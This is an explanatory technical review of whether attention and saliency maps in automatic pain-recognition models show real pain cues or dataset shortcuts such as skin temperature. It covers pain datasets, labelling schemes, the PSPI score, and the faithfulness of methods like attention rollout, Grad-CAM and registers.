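# Whether attention maps in pain-recognition models show pain cues or shortcuts such as temperature

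## What pain-recognition models learn from, and what would count as a pain cue

Automatic pain recognition uses computers to estimate a person's pain, usually from video of the face or from body signals such as heart rate and sweating. Researchers have worked on it for some twenty years, mainly for people who cannot report their own pain, such as infants, patients in intensive care and people with dementia. Current systems are machine-learning models trained on thousands of short recordings, each with a label that represents an amount of pain. Training adjusts a model's internal weights so that its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Because nobody writes the model's rules by hand, researchers don't know beforehand which features of the recordings it will use, so papers often include heat maps alongside accuracy figures. These heat maps, also called saliency maps, colour each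 region of the input by its supposed importance to the output. An attention map is a type of saliency map that shows the weights with which a transformer, a widely used type of neural network, combines the parts of its input.

*PainFormer* (Gkikas, Fernandez Rojas and Tsiknakis, 2025) includes attention maps for a model that accepts many kinds of input. On an ordinary colour frame, the attention was mainly between the eyebrows, with some on the chin, both places where pain shows. On a thermal frame, in which brighter means warmer, it was around the eyes and at the two sides of the mouth, which were bright in the image. The paper attributes the attention on the thermal frame to temperature, not facial movement.

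If the model is responding to bright skin in the thermal frame, perhaps pain warms the face and the model has picked up a sign of pain that a nurse couldn't see. Or perhaps bright skin happened to coincide with the pain label in these recordings, in which case the model will make mistakes on people who are warm for other reasons. The attention map looks the same in both cases. A network also generated the thermal frame from the colour video, without using a thermal camera. Telling which explanation is right requires knowing what went into the model and what its labels recorded.

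### Inputs and outputs

Colour video shows the shape and movement of the face. A thermal camera records the heat the skin gives off. A depth camera records how far each point is from the lens, so lighting has little effect on how it captures the shape of a face.

The body signals come from sensors on the skin. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the electrical activity of the heart, and an electromyogram (EMG) records that of a muscle. Skin conductance, also called electrodermal activity or galvanic skin response, rises as sweat glands become active under stress or arousal. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light into the head and uses the light that scatters back to estimate how much oxygen the blood in the outer brain is carrying. PainFormer first turns every signal into a picture, for instance by plotting the ECG as a curve, so that one network can handle them all. This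 network, an encoder, reduces each picture to 160 numbers, called an embedding, and a second network turns the embeddings into a pain category.

A model's output depends on the task researchers set. In the most common task, the model chooses between "no pain" and the strongest pain in the dataset. Guessing would give 50% accuracy; Gkikas and colleagues reached 76.29% from colour video and 88.99% from skin conductance. Other models choose among three or five grades of pain, or give a score for every video frame. The model in *Physiological and behavioral profiling for nociceptive pain estimation using personalized multitask learning* (Lopez-Martinez, Rudovic and Picard, 2017) estimates a pain level every half second from the latest six seconds of signal.

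### Three kinds of label, none of them pain

A model can only learn to reproduce its labels, so what it learns depends on where they come from. *Using AI to Detect Pain through Facial Expressions* (De Sario, Haider and colleagues, 2023) sorts the sources of labels into self-report, observer assessment and study design. In study design, researchers infer pain from the circumstances, mainly from the strength of a painful stimulus they apply.

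Self-report is the accepted gold standard for measuring pain, but it is still a number that someone chooses on a scale. People typically give one number for a whole episode, after it ends, so the rating doesn't show when the pain rose or fell. The patients whom pain-recognition models would help most cannot provide a rating.

Observers miss a good deal of the pain that patients report. The best evidence comes from the UNBC-McMaster archive, a collection of videos of shoulder patients. *Painful Data*, by Lucey, Cohn and colleagues, describes the archive. Trained observers and patients both rated each of its 200 public clips, and their ratings correlated fairly well (0.74). Yet the observers gave a zero to 92 clips and the patients to only 35, so in at least 57 clips the patient reported pain and the observer saw none.

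Stimulus level is the easiest label to control but the furthest from what a person feels. *Survey on Pain Detection Using Machine Learning Models* (Fang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes pain, which arises in the brain, from nociception, the nervous system's response to a harmful stimulus. A stimulus label records neither, only the setting of a machine. For the MIntPAIN dataset, described in *Deep Multimodal Pain Recognition* (Haque, B. Bautista and colleagues, 2018), the researchers applied electrical pulses to volunteers' arms and hands. In one of two series, they set the four "pain levels" at 0.8, 1.0, 1.25 and 1.5 times the current that the volunteer had begun to call painful, so the lowest level was labelled as pain even though it was below that person's pain threshold. In the other series, the lowest level was the current at which the muscle first visibly moved.

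Lopez-Martinez and colleagues point out that some people grimace at slight pain and others hardly react to severe pain. In BioVid, the heat-pain dataset on which Gkikas and colleagues tested PainFormer, 20 of 87 participants did not react visibly to the stimuli, according to the University of Magdeburg's *The BioVid Heat Pain Database*. Their videos are still labelled up to the highest pain level. This matters for heat maps because, when a network must tell "very severe pain" from "no pain" on a face that does not move, training favours using something else in the picture.

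*Automatic vs. Human Recognition of Pain Intensity from Facial Expression* (Othman, Werner and colleagues, 2021) shows how little faces may reveal about pain induced in a laboratory. Two human observers watched clips of healthy adults under heat or electrical stimulation, each at three strengths, or under no stimulation. The observers identified the correct one of these seven conditions 21.1% of the time and a neural network did so 27.8% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. The researchers attribute this low accuracy to the fact that pain at ethically permitted levels often produces no facial response. Their models improved when training gave extra weight to clips with an apparent reaction.

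### Action units and the PSPI score

Facial coding is an attempt to make observation exact. The Facial Action Coding System breaks expressions down into 44 numbered muscle movements, or action units (AUs), and trained coders grade the strength of most of them from A (slight) to E (maximal), which count as 1 to 5. Kenneth Prkachin and Patricia Solomon found that a handful of these movements hold most of the information about pain, and combined them in the Prkachin and Solomon Pain Intensity score:

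PSPI = AU4 + max(AU6, AU7) + max(AU9, AU10) + AU43

AU4 lowers the brow. AU6 raises the cheeks and AU7 tightens the eyelids, but only the stronger of the two counts. The same rule applies to AU9, which wrinkles the nose, and AU10, which raises the upper lip. AU43 closes the eyes and is scored as either 0 or 1. The total ranges from 0 to 16.

Lucey and colleagues calculate the PSPI score of a frame coded 6C, 9B and 43. The brow contributes nothing, the cheeks 3, the nose 2 and the closed eyes 1, so PSPI = 0 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. This was the peak frame of a clip that the patient rated 9 out of 10 and the observers rated 5 out of 5. Another clip peaks at 4B, 6C, 12C and 43. The formula omits AU12, which pulls the corners of the lips, so PSPI = 2 + 3 + 0 + 1 = 6. The two scores are the same, but the patient rated the second clip 6 out of 10 and the observers rated it 2 out of 5.

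A bigger problem is that the PSPI score measures an expression whatever its cause. Othman and colleagues warn that disgust and happiness share muscle movements with pain and can raise the score. It can also be zero in someone who is in pain, or rise and fall as the muscles tense and relax while the pain stays constant. De Sario and colleagues report that Barua and colleagues (2022) tested a pain model on a database of spontaneous emotional expressions, which was never meant to contain pain, and obtained more than 95% accuracy. They could do so because a PSPI score can be computed for any face.

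PSPI was nevertheless the most common label in De Sario and colleagues' review, used in nine of 15 experiments, partly because it gives a number for every frame. In the UNBC-McMaster archive, 40,029 of 48,398 frames score 0. Accuracy alone is a poor measure on such data, because a program that always answered "0" would be right on 83% of the frames.

### The datasets

Most of the evidence on pain-recognition maps traces back to a few collections.

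| Dataset | People | Source of pain | Recordings | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNBC-McMaster | 25 shoulder patients | Moving the arm | Colour video | Self-report, observer rating, action units and PSPI |
| BioVid, Part A | 87 healthy volunteers | Heat on the right arm | Colour video, ECG, EMG, skin conductance | Stimulus level, 0 to 4 |
| AI4Pain 2024 | 65 volunteers | Electrical stimulation of forearm and hand | Colour video, fNIRS | No, low or high pain, from stimulus level |
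| MIntPAIN | 20 healthy volunteers | Electrical stimulation of arm and hand | Colour, depth and thermal video | Stimulus level, 0 to 4, plus self-report |

UNBC-McMaster is the exception because its participants already had pain. They came from physiotherapy clinics and a university campus, and more than half of the 129 people originally recruited were taking medication for their pain. The public clips show them moving either the sore arm or the unaffected one as far as it would go.

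For BioVid, the experimenters first found the temperature at which heat became painful for each person and the temperature at which the pain became unacceptable. These became levels 1 and 4, with two levels in between. Each participant then received 20 stimuli at each of the four levels, in random order, and each stimulus held its peak for four seconds. Another 20 recordings at a harmless 32°C form the "no pain" class. Each person therefore has 100 clips of 5.5 seconds, and the dataset has 8,700 clips in all.

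*The AI4Pain Grand Challenge 2024* (Fernandez-Rojas, Joseph and colleagues, 2024) presents AI4Pain, which began as a competition, as the first international one on acute pain using several kinds of sensor. *A Unified Tokenization Framework for Pain Recognition using Heterogeneous 3D Modalities* (2026) describes "low pain" as the weakest current that a participant felt as painful and "high pain" as the strongest that the participant could endure. According to AI4PAIN's *Data and Protocol*, the 2026 edition drops the face video and entrants must tell hand pain from arm pain, so the labels now record the pain's location instead of its intensity.

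MIntPAIN matters here because its thermal frames come from an actual thermal camera.

Many models described as clinical tools were trained on data from healthy people in a laboratory. Six of the eight adult datasets that Fang and colleagues list consist of healthy volunteers. *Multi-Representation Diagrams for Pain Recognition* (2025) reports that the AI4Pain participants had to confirm that they had no chronic pain and took no regular medication, and it adds that hospital use would need much further study. Researchers have good reasons to start with volunteers, because they can repeat a calibrated stimulus dozens of times, which they could not do to a patient. But a few seconds of heat that a person expects and has agreed to may not look like a night of cancer pain. De Sario and colleagues suspect that this difference is part of why reliable clinical tools have been so hard to build.

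De Sario and colleagues' review includes a study of 1,189 surgical patients and another of 50 children who had their appendix removed, but the volunteer datasets still dominate. *OpenAHBU* (November 2026), a toolkit for analysing facial behaviour, uses BioVid and MIntPAIN for pain, with stimulus level as the label. A newer collection, *SILVER-Pain Dataset* (2026), has self-report labels from younger and older people. Its makers also recorded thermal and depth video but left both out of the open release.

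### Testing on people outside the training set

A hundred clips of one person share features such as a beard, glasses and resting heart rate. If some of the clips are used for training and the rest for testing, a model can do well by recognising the person. Leave-one-subject-out testing prevents this. With BioVid, researchers train a model on 86 people and test it on the 87th, repeat this until each person has been left out once, and average the results. The University of Magdeburg recommends this method, but says researchers must also choose features and settings anew in each round, because tuning a model on the whole database first lets the test person's data influence it.

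Lopez-Martinez and colleagues trained on each participant's first 48 stimuli and tested on the same participant's last 22, which measures how well a model works on people whose earlier data it was trained on. The 2024 edition of AI4PAIN's *Data and Protocol* sets a single split by person, with 41 people for training, 12 for validation and 12 for the final test.

However, a volunteer left out of training was still recorded in the same laboratory as the rest. The 87th volunteer had the same apparatus and the same timing of stimuli as the other 86, so testing on that person cannot reveal whether a model relies on features of the laboratory. Only data from elsewhere can reveal this, and *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment*, a 2026 review, finds that most studies of pain recognition from faces measure performance within a single dataset.

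### Pain cues and shortcuts

A *pain cue* is a feature that changes because the person is in pain, and still does so with new people, places and equipment. A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the pain label in the original data for reasons other than pain, and stops predicting it when those reasons no longer hold. Both raise accuracy on the original data, so the difference usually becomes visible only when circumstances change.

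Temperature could be a pain cue or a shortcut. Gkikas and colleagues cite a study in which people's faces grew warmer after a painful stimulus, possibly because of changes in blood flow. If this warming occurs in most people and a model responds to it, the model is using a pain cue. But hot rooms, fever and physical exertion also warm the face. If the patients with infected wounds on a surgical ward have both the most pain and the highest temperatures, a model trained there could learn to treat warmth as a sign of pain. It would do well in leave-one-subject-out testing because the held-out patients would fit the same pattern, but it would give a high pain score to someone with influenza and little or no pain.

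A pain cue need not be exclusive to pain. People also lower their brows in anger or concentration, but brow lowering is still a pain cue under this definition because pain causes it. The remaining concern is that it can cause false alarms. Brightness in a thermal frame raises a more basic concern, because pain may not have affected it at all.

Attention maps are weak evidence that a model uses pain cues, because they show locations and a cue is a change. For example, the bright areas in PainFormer's thermal frame included the skin around the eyes, where AU6 and AU7 act. Highlighting there could come from a model that responds to tightening eyelids, to warmth, or just to the presence of eyes.

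### Plausible and faithful maps

Even the claim that a model uses a region needs evidence. An explanation is *plausible* if it looks right to a human expert, and *faithful* if it reflects what actually drives the model's output. Suppose a map highlights a patient's furrowed brow in a colour frame. A pain nurse would find this plausible. But if covering the brow with a grey patch leaves the pain score unchanged, and darkening the wall behind the patient makes it drop sharply, the map is not faithful. A map that highlighted the wall would look absurd to the nurse but would accurately show what this flawed model relies on.

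*Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measures this gap on the UNBC-McMaster videos. Its explanations are lists of action units, but the same reasoning applies to maps. The model first gives each action unit a value between 0 and 1 and then computes its pain output from those values, so the researchers can set one value to zero and check whether the output changes. They compared the units that the model invoked with the units in the PSPI formula. Agreement was 0.08 after ordinary training. It rose to 0.57 when they added a training penalty for cases where removing a PSPI unit did not lower the pain output or removing any other unit changed it.

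The second figure deserves some caution because, as the researchers acknowledge, they had given the model the formula and were checking whether it would follow it. The first figure is more informative because the version with an agreement of 0.08 was the better detector. Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen painful example scores higher than a painless one, was 0.83, against 0.79 for the version with the penalty. Fairly good detection on held-out patients therefore did not show that the model relied on the muscles a clinician would name.

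## How attention and saliency maps are computed, and what they leave out

Attention maps are appealing as evidence largely because their weights come directly from the model's calculation. But the maps omit other numbers from that calculation, and including them can reverse the impression a map gives. This is easiest to see by following one video frame through a vision transformer, a transformer that works on images.

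### From image to map

A vision transformer first cuts the frame into square patches. ViT-B/16, a common version, divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 14 rows of 14 patches, each 16 pixels square, for a total of 196. The model turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token, and adds information about the patch's position. It also adds a classification token, usually written CLS, that doesn't correspond to any patch. This token gathers information from the others and is the only input to the final classifier.

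The gathering happens in attention layers. A layer multiplies each token by three matrices, whose entries come from training, to produce three new lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much information passes between them, and the value is the information that passes. The whole operation fits on one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

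Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, with one row for each token. Each query and key is a list of d numbers. QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, calculated by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Dividing by √d gives the scores and stops them from growing just because the lists are long. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the row's total. Multiplying by V then gives each token a weighted average of the values.

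Each layer runs this operation in several parallel "heads", each with its own matrices. ViT-B/16 has 12 layers of 12 heads, so one frame produces 144 tables of weights, each with 197 rows and 197 columns. A skip connection then adds the heads' result to what each token already contained, and a small feed-forward network transforms each token separately.

The simplest map uses only the last layer's row of weights with which the CLS token combines the other tokens. Researchers average this row over the heads, drop the CLS token's weight on itself, arrange the remaining 196 numbers in a 14 by 14 grid and enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) describes the enlargement, which uses interpolation to blend neighbouring squares. The blending smooths the map and makes it look more precise than it is.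 On a face, a bright area that seems to follow the edge of an eyelid may come from one or two coarse squares.

### A high weight that contributes almost nothing

Suppose a frame has only three patches, showing a piece of wall, the brow and the mouth. Queries and keys have four numbers each, so √d is 2. For simplicity, the value vectors have two numbers each, and the CLS token's weight on itself is zero. The CLS token's query has dot products of 4, 2 and 0 with the three keys, and dividing by 2 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. Raising e to those powers gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives attention weights of 0.665 for the wall, 0.245 for the brow and 0.090 for the mouth.

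| Patch | Attention weight | Value vector | Weight × value | Length of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.665 | (0.02, −0.01) | (0.013, −0.007) | 0.015 |
| Brow | 0.245 | (3, 1) | (0.734, 0.245) | 0.774 |
| Mouth | 0.090 | (−1, 2) | (−0.090, 0.180) | 0.201 |

The output is the sum of the fourth column, about (0.66, 0.42). An attention map would show the wall as by far the brightest patch, yet the brow contributes about fifty times as much to the output. Setting the wall's value vector to zero would change the output only to (0.64, 0.42).

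Attention to the wall makes the update smaller but adds no information about the wall. The weights must add up to 1, so any weight on the wall reduces the weight left for the brow and mouth. Without the wall patch, their weights would rise to 0.73 and 0.27, and the output would be (1.92, 1.27), which is about three times as large but points in nearly the same direction.

Trained models can give large attention weights to inputs that contribute little to the output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, studied BERT, a language model, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The markers that separate passages received very large attention weights, but their transformed value vectors were so short that they contributed little. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, found a similar pattern in a vision transformer, where a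 head in the last layer put most of its weight on uninformative patches, such as background. The value vectors there were clearly smaller than elsewhere, though not as close to zero as in BERT. Bondarenko and colleagues attribute the pattern to softmax, which always distributes a total weight of 1, even when the best update is no update. Training therefore leads some heads to put the weight where it will change little.

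### Tracing the weights back to the image

Even with ordinary value vectors, a last-layer map may not show where in the image the information came from, because every earlier layer has mixed the patches' contents together. The token at the cheek's position, for example, no longer describes only the cheek. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the original patches.

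Rollout starts with one table of weights per layer, A, averaged over the heads. It has to account for the skip connection, which adds the new information to the old. If V is a layer's input, its output is V + AV, which equals (A + I)V, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Halving the sum makes each row add up to 1 again. Rollout then multiplies the tables of all L layers:

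Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

Rollout = Â(L) · … · Â(2) · Â(1)

The multiplication adds up every route by which information could travel from a patch to the CLS token. Suppose the CLS token's attention weight on the cheek is 0.8 in the second of two layers, and the cheek token's weights in the first layer are 0.9 on the brow and 0.1 on itself. After the correction for skip connections, the step from cheek to CLS counts as 0.4, the step from brow to cheek as 0.45, and the cheek's link to itself as 0.55. The route through the cheek therefore adds 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18 to the brow's score and 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22 to the cheek's own, whereas a last-layer map would assign all of this weight to the cheek.

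Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small language model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Across 2,000 sentences, the correlation with these changes was 0.29 for the last layer's raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. Rollout improved the correlation less for a model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. They compared both methods with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word, and found correlations of 0.09 for raw weights and 0.13 for rollout. They advise caution because rollout relies on many simplifying assumptions.

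The choice between the two methods also affects attention maps in pain models. *Fully-attentive and interpretable* (Fiorentini, Onal Ertugrul and Salah, 2022) shows different bright regions from the last layer and from rollout for the same frames of a patient in pain.

Rollout also has the problem shown in the three-patch example, because it multiplies attention weights and ignores values. It leaves out the feed-forward networks too. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) defends it as the closest available readout of how a transformer routes information. That is a fair description, but a patch can get a high rollout score even when little of the information routed from it affects the prediction.

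### Methods that use the predicted class

Neither last-layer attention nor rollout uses the model's answer, so the map for a given frame is the same whether a researcher wants to know why the model said "pain" or what counted in favour of "no pain". A bright brow on the map could mean that lowered eyebrows raised the pain score or that relaxed eyebrows reduced it. In a two-part design like PainFormer's, an attention map of the encoder also leaves out the second network, which chooses the pain category.

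Other methods use gradients to take the model's answer into account. A gradient measures how much an output, such as the score for "pain", would change if one number inside the model changed slightly.

**Gradient-weighted relevance** is the method of Chefer and colleagues. It starts at the output with a relevance of 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others. Working backwards, it divides the relevance at each layer among that layer's inputs according to how much each contributed, while keeping the total constant. This gives every attention weight a relevance R. The method multiplies R by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight, written ∇A, sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads:

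Ā = I + average over heads of (∇A × R)⁺

Chefer and colleagues' method then multiplies the tables Ā across the layers, as rollout does. Because the backward pass runs through the value vectors and feed-forward networks, a patch like the wall in the example should receive little credit. Chefer and colleagues compared their method with rollout and raw attention on everyday photographs. They masked the highest-rated pixels first and measured the model's average accuracy as more of the image was masked. Lower scores are better, because masking the pixels the model relies on should reduce its accuracy. Their method scored 17.0, rollout 20.1 and raw attention 24.0. *A Full Transformer-based Framework for Automatic Pain Estimation using Videos* (Gkikas and Tsiknakis, 2024) used Chefer and colleagues' method for its maps of faces in pain.

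**Grad-CAM** was designed for convolutional networks, an older type of image model. It takes the output of one late layer, which consists of many coarse grids, each recording how strongly some feature is present at each place. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid's values, adds the weighted grids together, keeps only the positive values and enlarges the result, which remains coarse. Transformers have no such grids, so researchers must decide what to use instead. Some arrange the patch tokens in a grid, whereas Chefer and colleagues used the CLS token's attention weights in the last layer. "Grad-CAM" can therefore refer to different calculations in different papers.

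**Integrated gradients** scores each pixel of the input image. It starts from a baseline image, often plain black, and changes it in small steps into the real frame, measuring the gradient of the class score with respect to every pixel at each step. A pixel's score is its average gradient multiplied by the difference between its real and baseline values. With a black baseline, a black pixel therefore always scores zero, and a bright pixel's gradient is multiplied by a larger number than a dark pixel's. In thermal frames, warm skin can stand out partly because of this multiplication.

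| Method | What it uses | Does it depend on the class? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | Weights of one layer | No | Values, earlier layers, the classifier |
| Attention rollout | Weights of all layers, skip connections | No | Values, feed-forward networks, the classifier |
| Gradient-weighted relevance | Relevance and gradients through all layers | Yes | Evidence against the class |
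| Grad-CAM | Features and gradients of one layer | Yes | Fine detail, evidence against the class |
| Integrated gradients | Pixel gradients between a baseline and the frame | Yes by definition, often little in practice | The route through the model |

The qualification in the last row comes from Chefer and colleagues, who observed that methods of this kind tend to produce similar maps for different classes.

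### Is attention an explanation?

The argument over attention maps began with text. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) examined language models that had an attention layer over the words. The attention weights did not consistently agree with other measures of importance, such as gradients and the effect of deleting each word. Jain and Wallace also tested whether different attention weights would change the prediction. They shuffled the attention weights of trained models, then searched for weights as far as possible from the originals that left the output nearly unchanged. Such weights were often easy to find. The argument is that if two very different sets of weights lead to the same prediction, neither can be the reason for it.

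*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) repeats an example from earlier work, in which a model reads a short text about John and Sandra and has to work out where John has gone. Moving the attention to an irrelevant word hardly affected the answer. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) applied the same tests to patients' notes, and the predictions did not change in a large majority of cases.

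In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected to how Jain and Wallace obtained their alternative weights. In a working model, the weights depend on the words and on everything the model has learned. Jain and Wallace ignored this dependence and set the weights freely, so their alternatives may be ones that no trained model would produce, which would make them poor evidence against the original weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that the conclusion depends on the meaning of "explanation". Alternative weights show that attention is not the only possible account of a prediction, but it can still be a reasonable one.

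*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) notes that Jain and Wallace compared complete rankings of words, so differences in the order of the many unimportant words could outweigh agreement on the most important ones. The paper also shows that agreement depends on how the model is trained, since a different training method raised the correlation between attention and gradients by about 65% on average.

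Jain and Wallace's most useful point for image models is that a weight should not count as an importance score until someone has checked it against what happens to the output. Their shuffling experiment transfers less well because it altered a single attention layer, while a vision transformer has a dozen or so, with later layers building on earlier ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection suggests a better check, which is to leave the model intact and change the image so that the model computes new weights. Their looser sense of "explanation" is harder to accept for a pain model, because an explanation can be plausible without reflecting how the model reached its output.

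### Bright patches in empty areas

The attention maps of vision transformers can also contain isolated bright spots, often on plain background such as sky. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) describes these spots in several widely used models and traces them to tokens with an unusually large norm, which is the length of a token's vector of numbers. In the largest version of DINOv2, a general-purpose image model from Meta, most tokens had a norm below 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150. These high-norm tokens sat on patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

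To find out what the tokens contained, the researchers trained simple classifiers on single tokens. The classifiers correctly predicted a token's position in the image 41.7% of the time for normal tokens and 22.8% for high-norm ones. High-norm tokens were much better for identifying the subject of the whole image, with 79.1% accuracy on photographs of aircraft, compared with 17.1% for normal tokens. The researchers interpret this to mean that the model discards the contents of redundant patches and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

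This differs from Bondarenko and colleagues' account, in which the background patches carry little information. Both patterns may occur, in different models or heads. A bright patch does not show that anything at that spot mattered in either case, so a pain map that highlights a wall or image border does not prove the model used a shortcut, nor does a highlighted brow prove it used a pain cue. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that the affected patches gather at the edges of images. Face crops also have edges, and a forehead or cheek may be uniform enough to produce the same effect, although these studies did not test faces in pain.

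To remove the spots, Darcet and colleagues gave the model a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch and that the model discards at the end. Even one register made the visible spots disappear, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. However, the model must be retrained from scratch.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found a way around this. In one model, fewer than ten of a layer's internal units appeared to drive the formation of the high-norm tokens. By editing the activity of such units, the researchers could choose where the tokens appeared. They then shifted the high norms to an extra token outside the image, which cleaned up the map without reducing accuracy. Switching the units off instead lowered accuracy by about 20%, so the model needs the high-norm tokens but doesn't need them at any particular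 place in the image.

*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) reports this problem in a household robot. One fixed square of the camera image had a norm of 313, compared with an average of 22, whatever the robot was looking at. Adding registers to the trained model did not help at first, because early in further training the model kept using the old squares in the same way. After longer training with registers and other spare tokens, the attention followed the object the robot was reaching for.

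Other recent work suggests that registers only partly solve the problem. Darcet and colleagues had seen it only in the larger versions of DINOv2. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work on more models and found high-norm tokens in many small ones, which matters for pain research because its models are small. It also found bright spots in attention maps where the tokens had ordinary norms, so checking the norms is not enough to show that a map is reliable.

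In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) scored each patch by how similar its token was to the CLS token, then checked whether the highest-scoring patch lay on the main object in the picture. It did in 42.7% of images for a standard vision transformer, 41.5% for one with registers, and 68.4% for a convolutional network. Masking the top-scoring half of the patches barely changed accuracy, while masking low-scoring patches reduced it sharply. A map of these scores would therefore have mostly highlighted the patches the model needed least.

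Shi and colleagues attribute this to training with one label for the whole image, which doesn't indicate where the object is. Information about the object spreads into the more numerous background patches, and the CLS token collects it there. Pain models are also trained with labels that apply to a whole frame or clip. The proposed fix makes the CLS token favour patches whose features change little under smoothing, and it too has to be in place during training.

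Similar effects occur in models that answer questions about pictures. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that removing one of these attention-absorbing patches changed the map but left the answers nearly the same. The freed attention went mostly to a text token, not to the object in question.

### How the maps perform on medical images

Maps can go wrong in many ways, so their accuracy has to be measured. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared seven mapping methods on a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. For 116 test scans, they removed patches in the order each map ranked them and tracked how the model's confidence fell (deletion). They also restored the patches to an empty image in the same order (insertion). A faithful map should give a low deletion figure and a high insertion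 figure.

| Order of patches | Depends on class? | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 0.512 | 0.505 |
| Last-layer attention | No | 0.407 | 0.562 |
| Attention rollout | No | 0.413 | 0.565 |
| Gradient attention rollout | Yes | 0.336 | 0.621 |
| Grad-CAM | Yes | 0.336 | 0.637 |
| Grad-CAM, averaged over the classes | No | 0.475 | 0.528 |

Gradient attention rollout is rollout with each weight multiplied by its gradient. The attention maps contained some information about what drove the model, since they beat a random order, but the best class-specific methods did considerably better. Much of their advantage came from using class information. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, it did worse than plain attention. Rollout did no better than the last layer alone.

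These figures come from one model with an accuracy of only 57%, and they depend on how patches are removed. Poolpol and colleagues obtained them by excluding patches from the attention calculation. When they painted the patches black instead, a random order scored 0.355 and the best method 0.346, so the test barely distinguished a good map from a meaningless one. This is probably because black squares are unlike anything in the training data and disrupt the model wherever they appear.

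Chung, Won and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, ranked the methods differently. They asked medical experts to draw boxes around the disease in 50 images from each of four datasets, then counted how often the brightest point of a map fell inside the box. Attention maps generally beat Grad-CAM on this measure, and Chefer and colleagues' method best matched the extent of the boxes. Two models for detecting polyps in the colon differed only in their initial training on everyday photographs, and their accuracies were 99.71% and 99.57%. The brightest point of the attention map fell inside the experts' box in 36% of images for one model and 96% for the other. Someone who saw only the maps from the model with 96% would probably conclude that accurate models base their predictions on polyps.

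Grad-CAM's opposite results in these two studies may partly reflect the different ways of adapting it to transformers. Results also vary between models. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, Barekatain and Glocker (2025) conclude that Grad-CAM consistently beats gradient attention rollout on blood cells and breast ultrasound, but their deletion results favour rollout for two of the four models on both datasets.

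The larger difference is that Poolpol and colleagues tested whether maps were faithful, while Chung and colleagues tested whether they were plausible. Checking a pain map against the muscles in the PSPI formula also tests plausibility.

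## Shortcuts that pain datasets make available

A model can benefit from a shortcut only if the shortcut helps predict the labels in the training data, so a dataset's design narrows down what a puzzling attention map could mean. Much depends on who supplied the painless examples, when in the session they were recorded, and how many there are. BioVid and AI4Pain differ so much in these respects that a feature with no predictive value in one could account for much of a model's accuracy in the other.

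### Features that stay the same within a person

Many results are based on the BioVid database. *Pain assessment using physiological responses/markers in different types of pain*, a 2026 scoping review, lists nine papers that used it and three that used the next most common open database of body signals.

The usual BioVid task is to tell "no pain" from the highest pain level, using 20 clips of each from each of the 87 volunteers, or 3,480 in all. If each person's skin temperature stayed constant during the session, a model that used only that temperature would receive the same input for all 40 of a person's clips. It would therefore give all 40 the same answer and get 20 right. Across all volunteers, it would get 1,740 clips right, exactly half, whatever rule it used to turn temperature into an answer.

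In leave-one-subject-out testing, any feature that is constant within a person, such as identity, age, glasses, the lighting on the day or a naturally warm face, scores 50% on its own, the same as guessing. PainFormer's 76.29% from BioVid's colour video must therefore depend on something that differs between clips of the same person.

The random order of the stimuli also weakens slow changes, such as the room warming up or the volunteer getting tired, as a shortcut. *Few-Shot Learning for Personalised Automated Pain Assessment* (2026) describes a recovery phase at 32°C after each stimulus, so heat and rest alternated throughout the session, and slow changes affect painful and painless clips about equally. One volunteer may by chance receive more of the strongest stimuli late in the session, but another will receive them early, and the model cannot determine which happened to a new person.

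Constant features can still help in combination with others. A skin temperature of 34.5°C is more informative if the model also has evidence that this person's face is usually at 34°C. *Few-Shot Learning for Personalised Automated Pain Assessment* applies this idea to heart and skin signals by comparing each new sample with labelled samples from the same person. This is a sensible way to account for differences between people, but it makes attention maps harder to interpret, because a region may matter only as a reference point.

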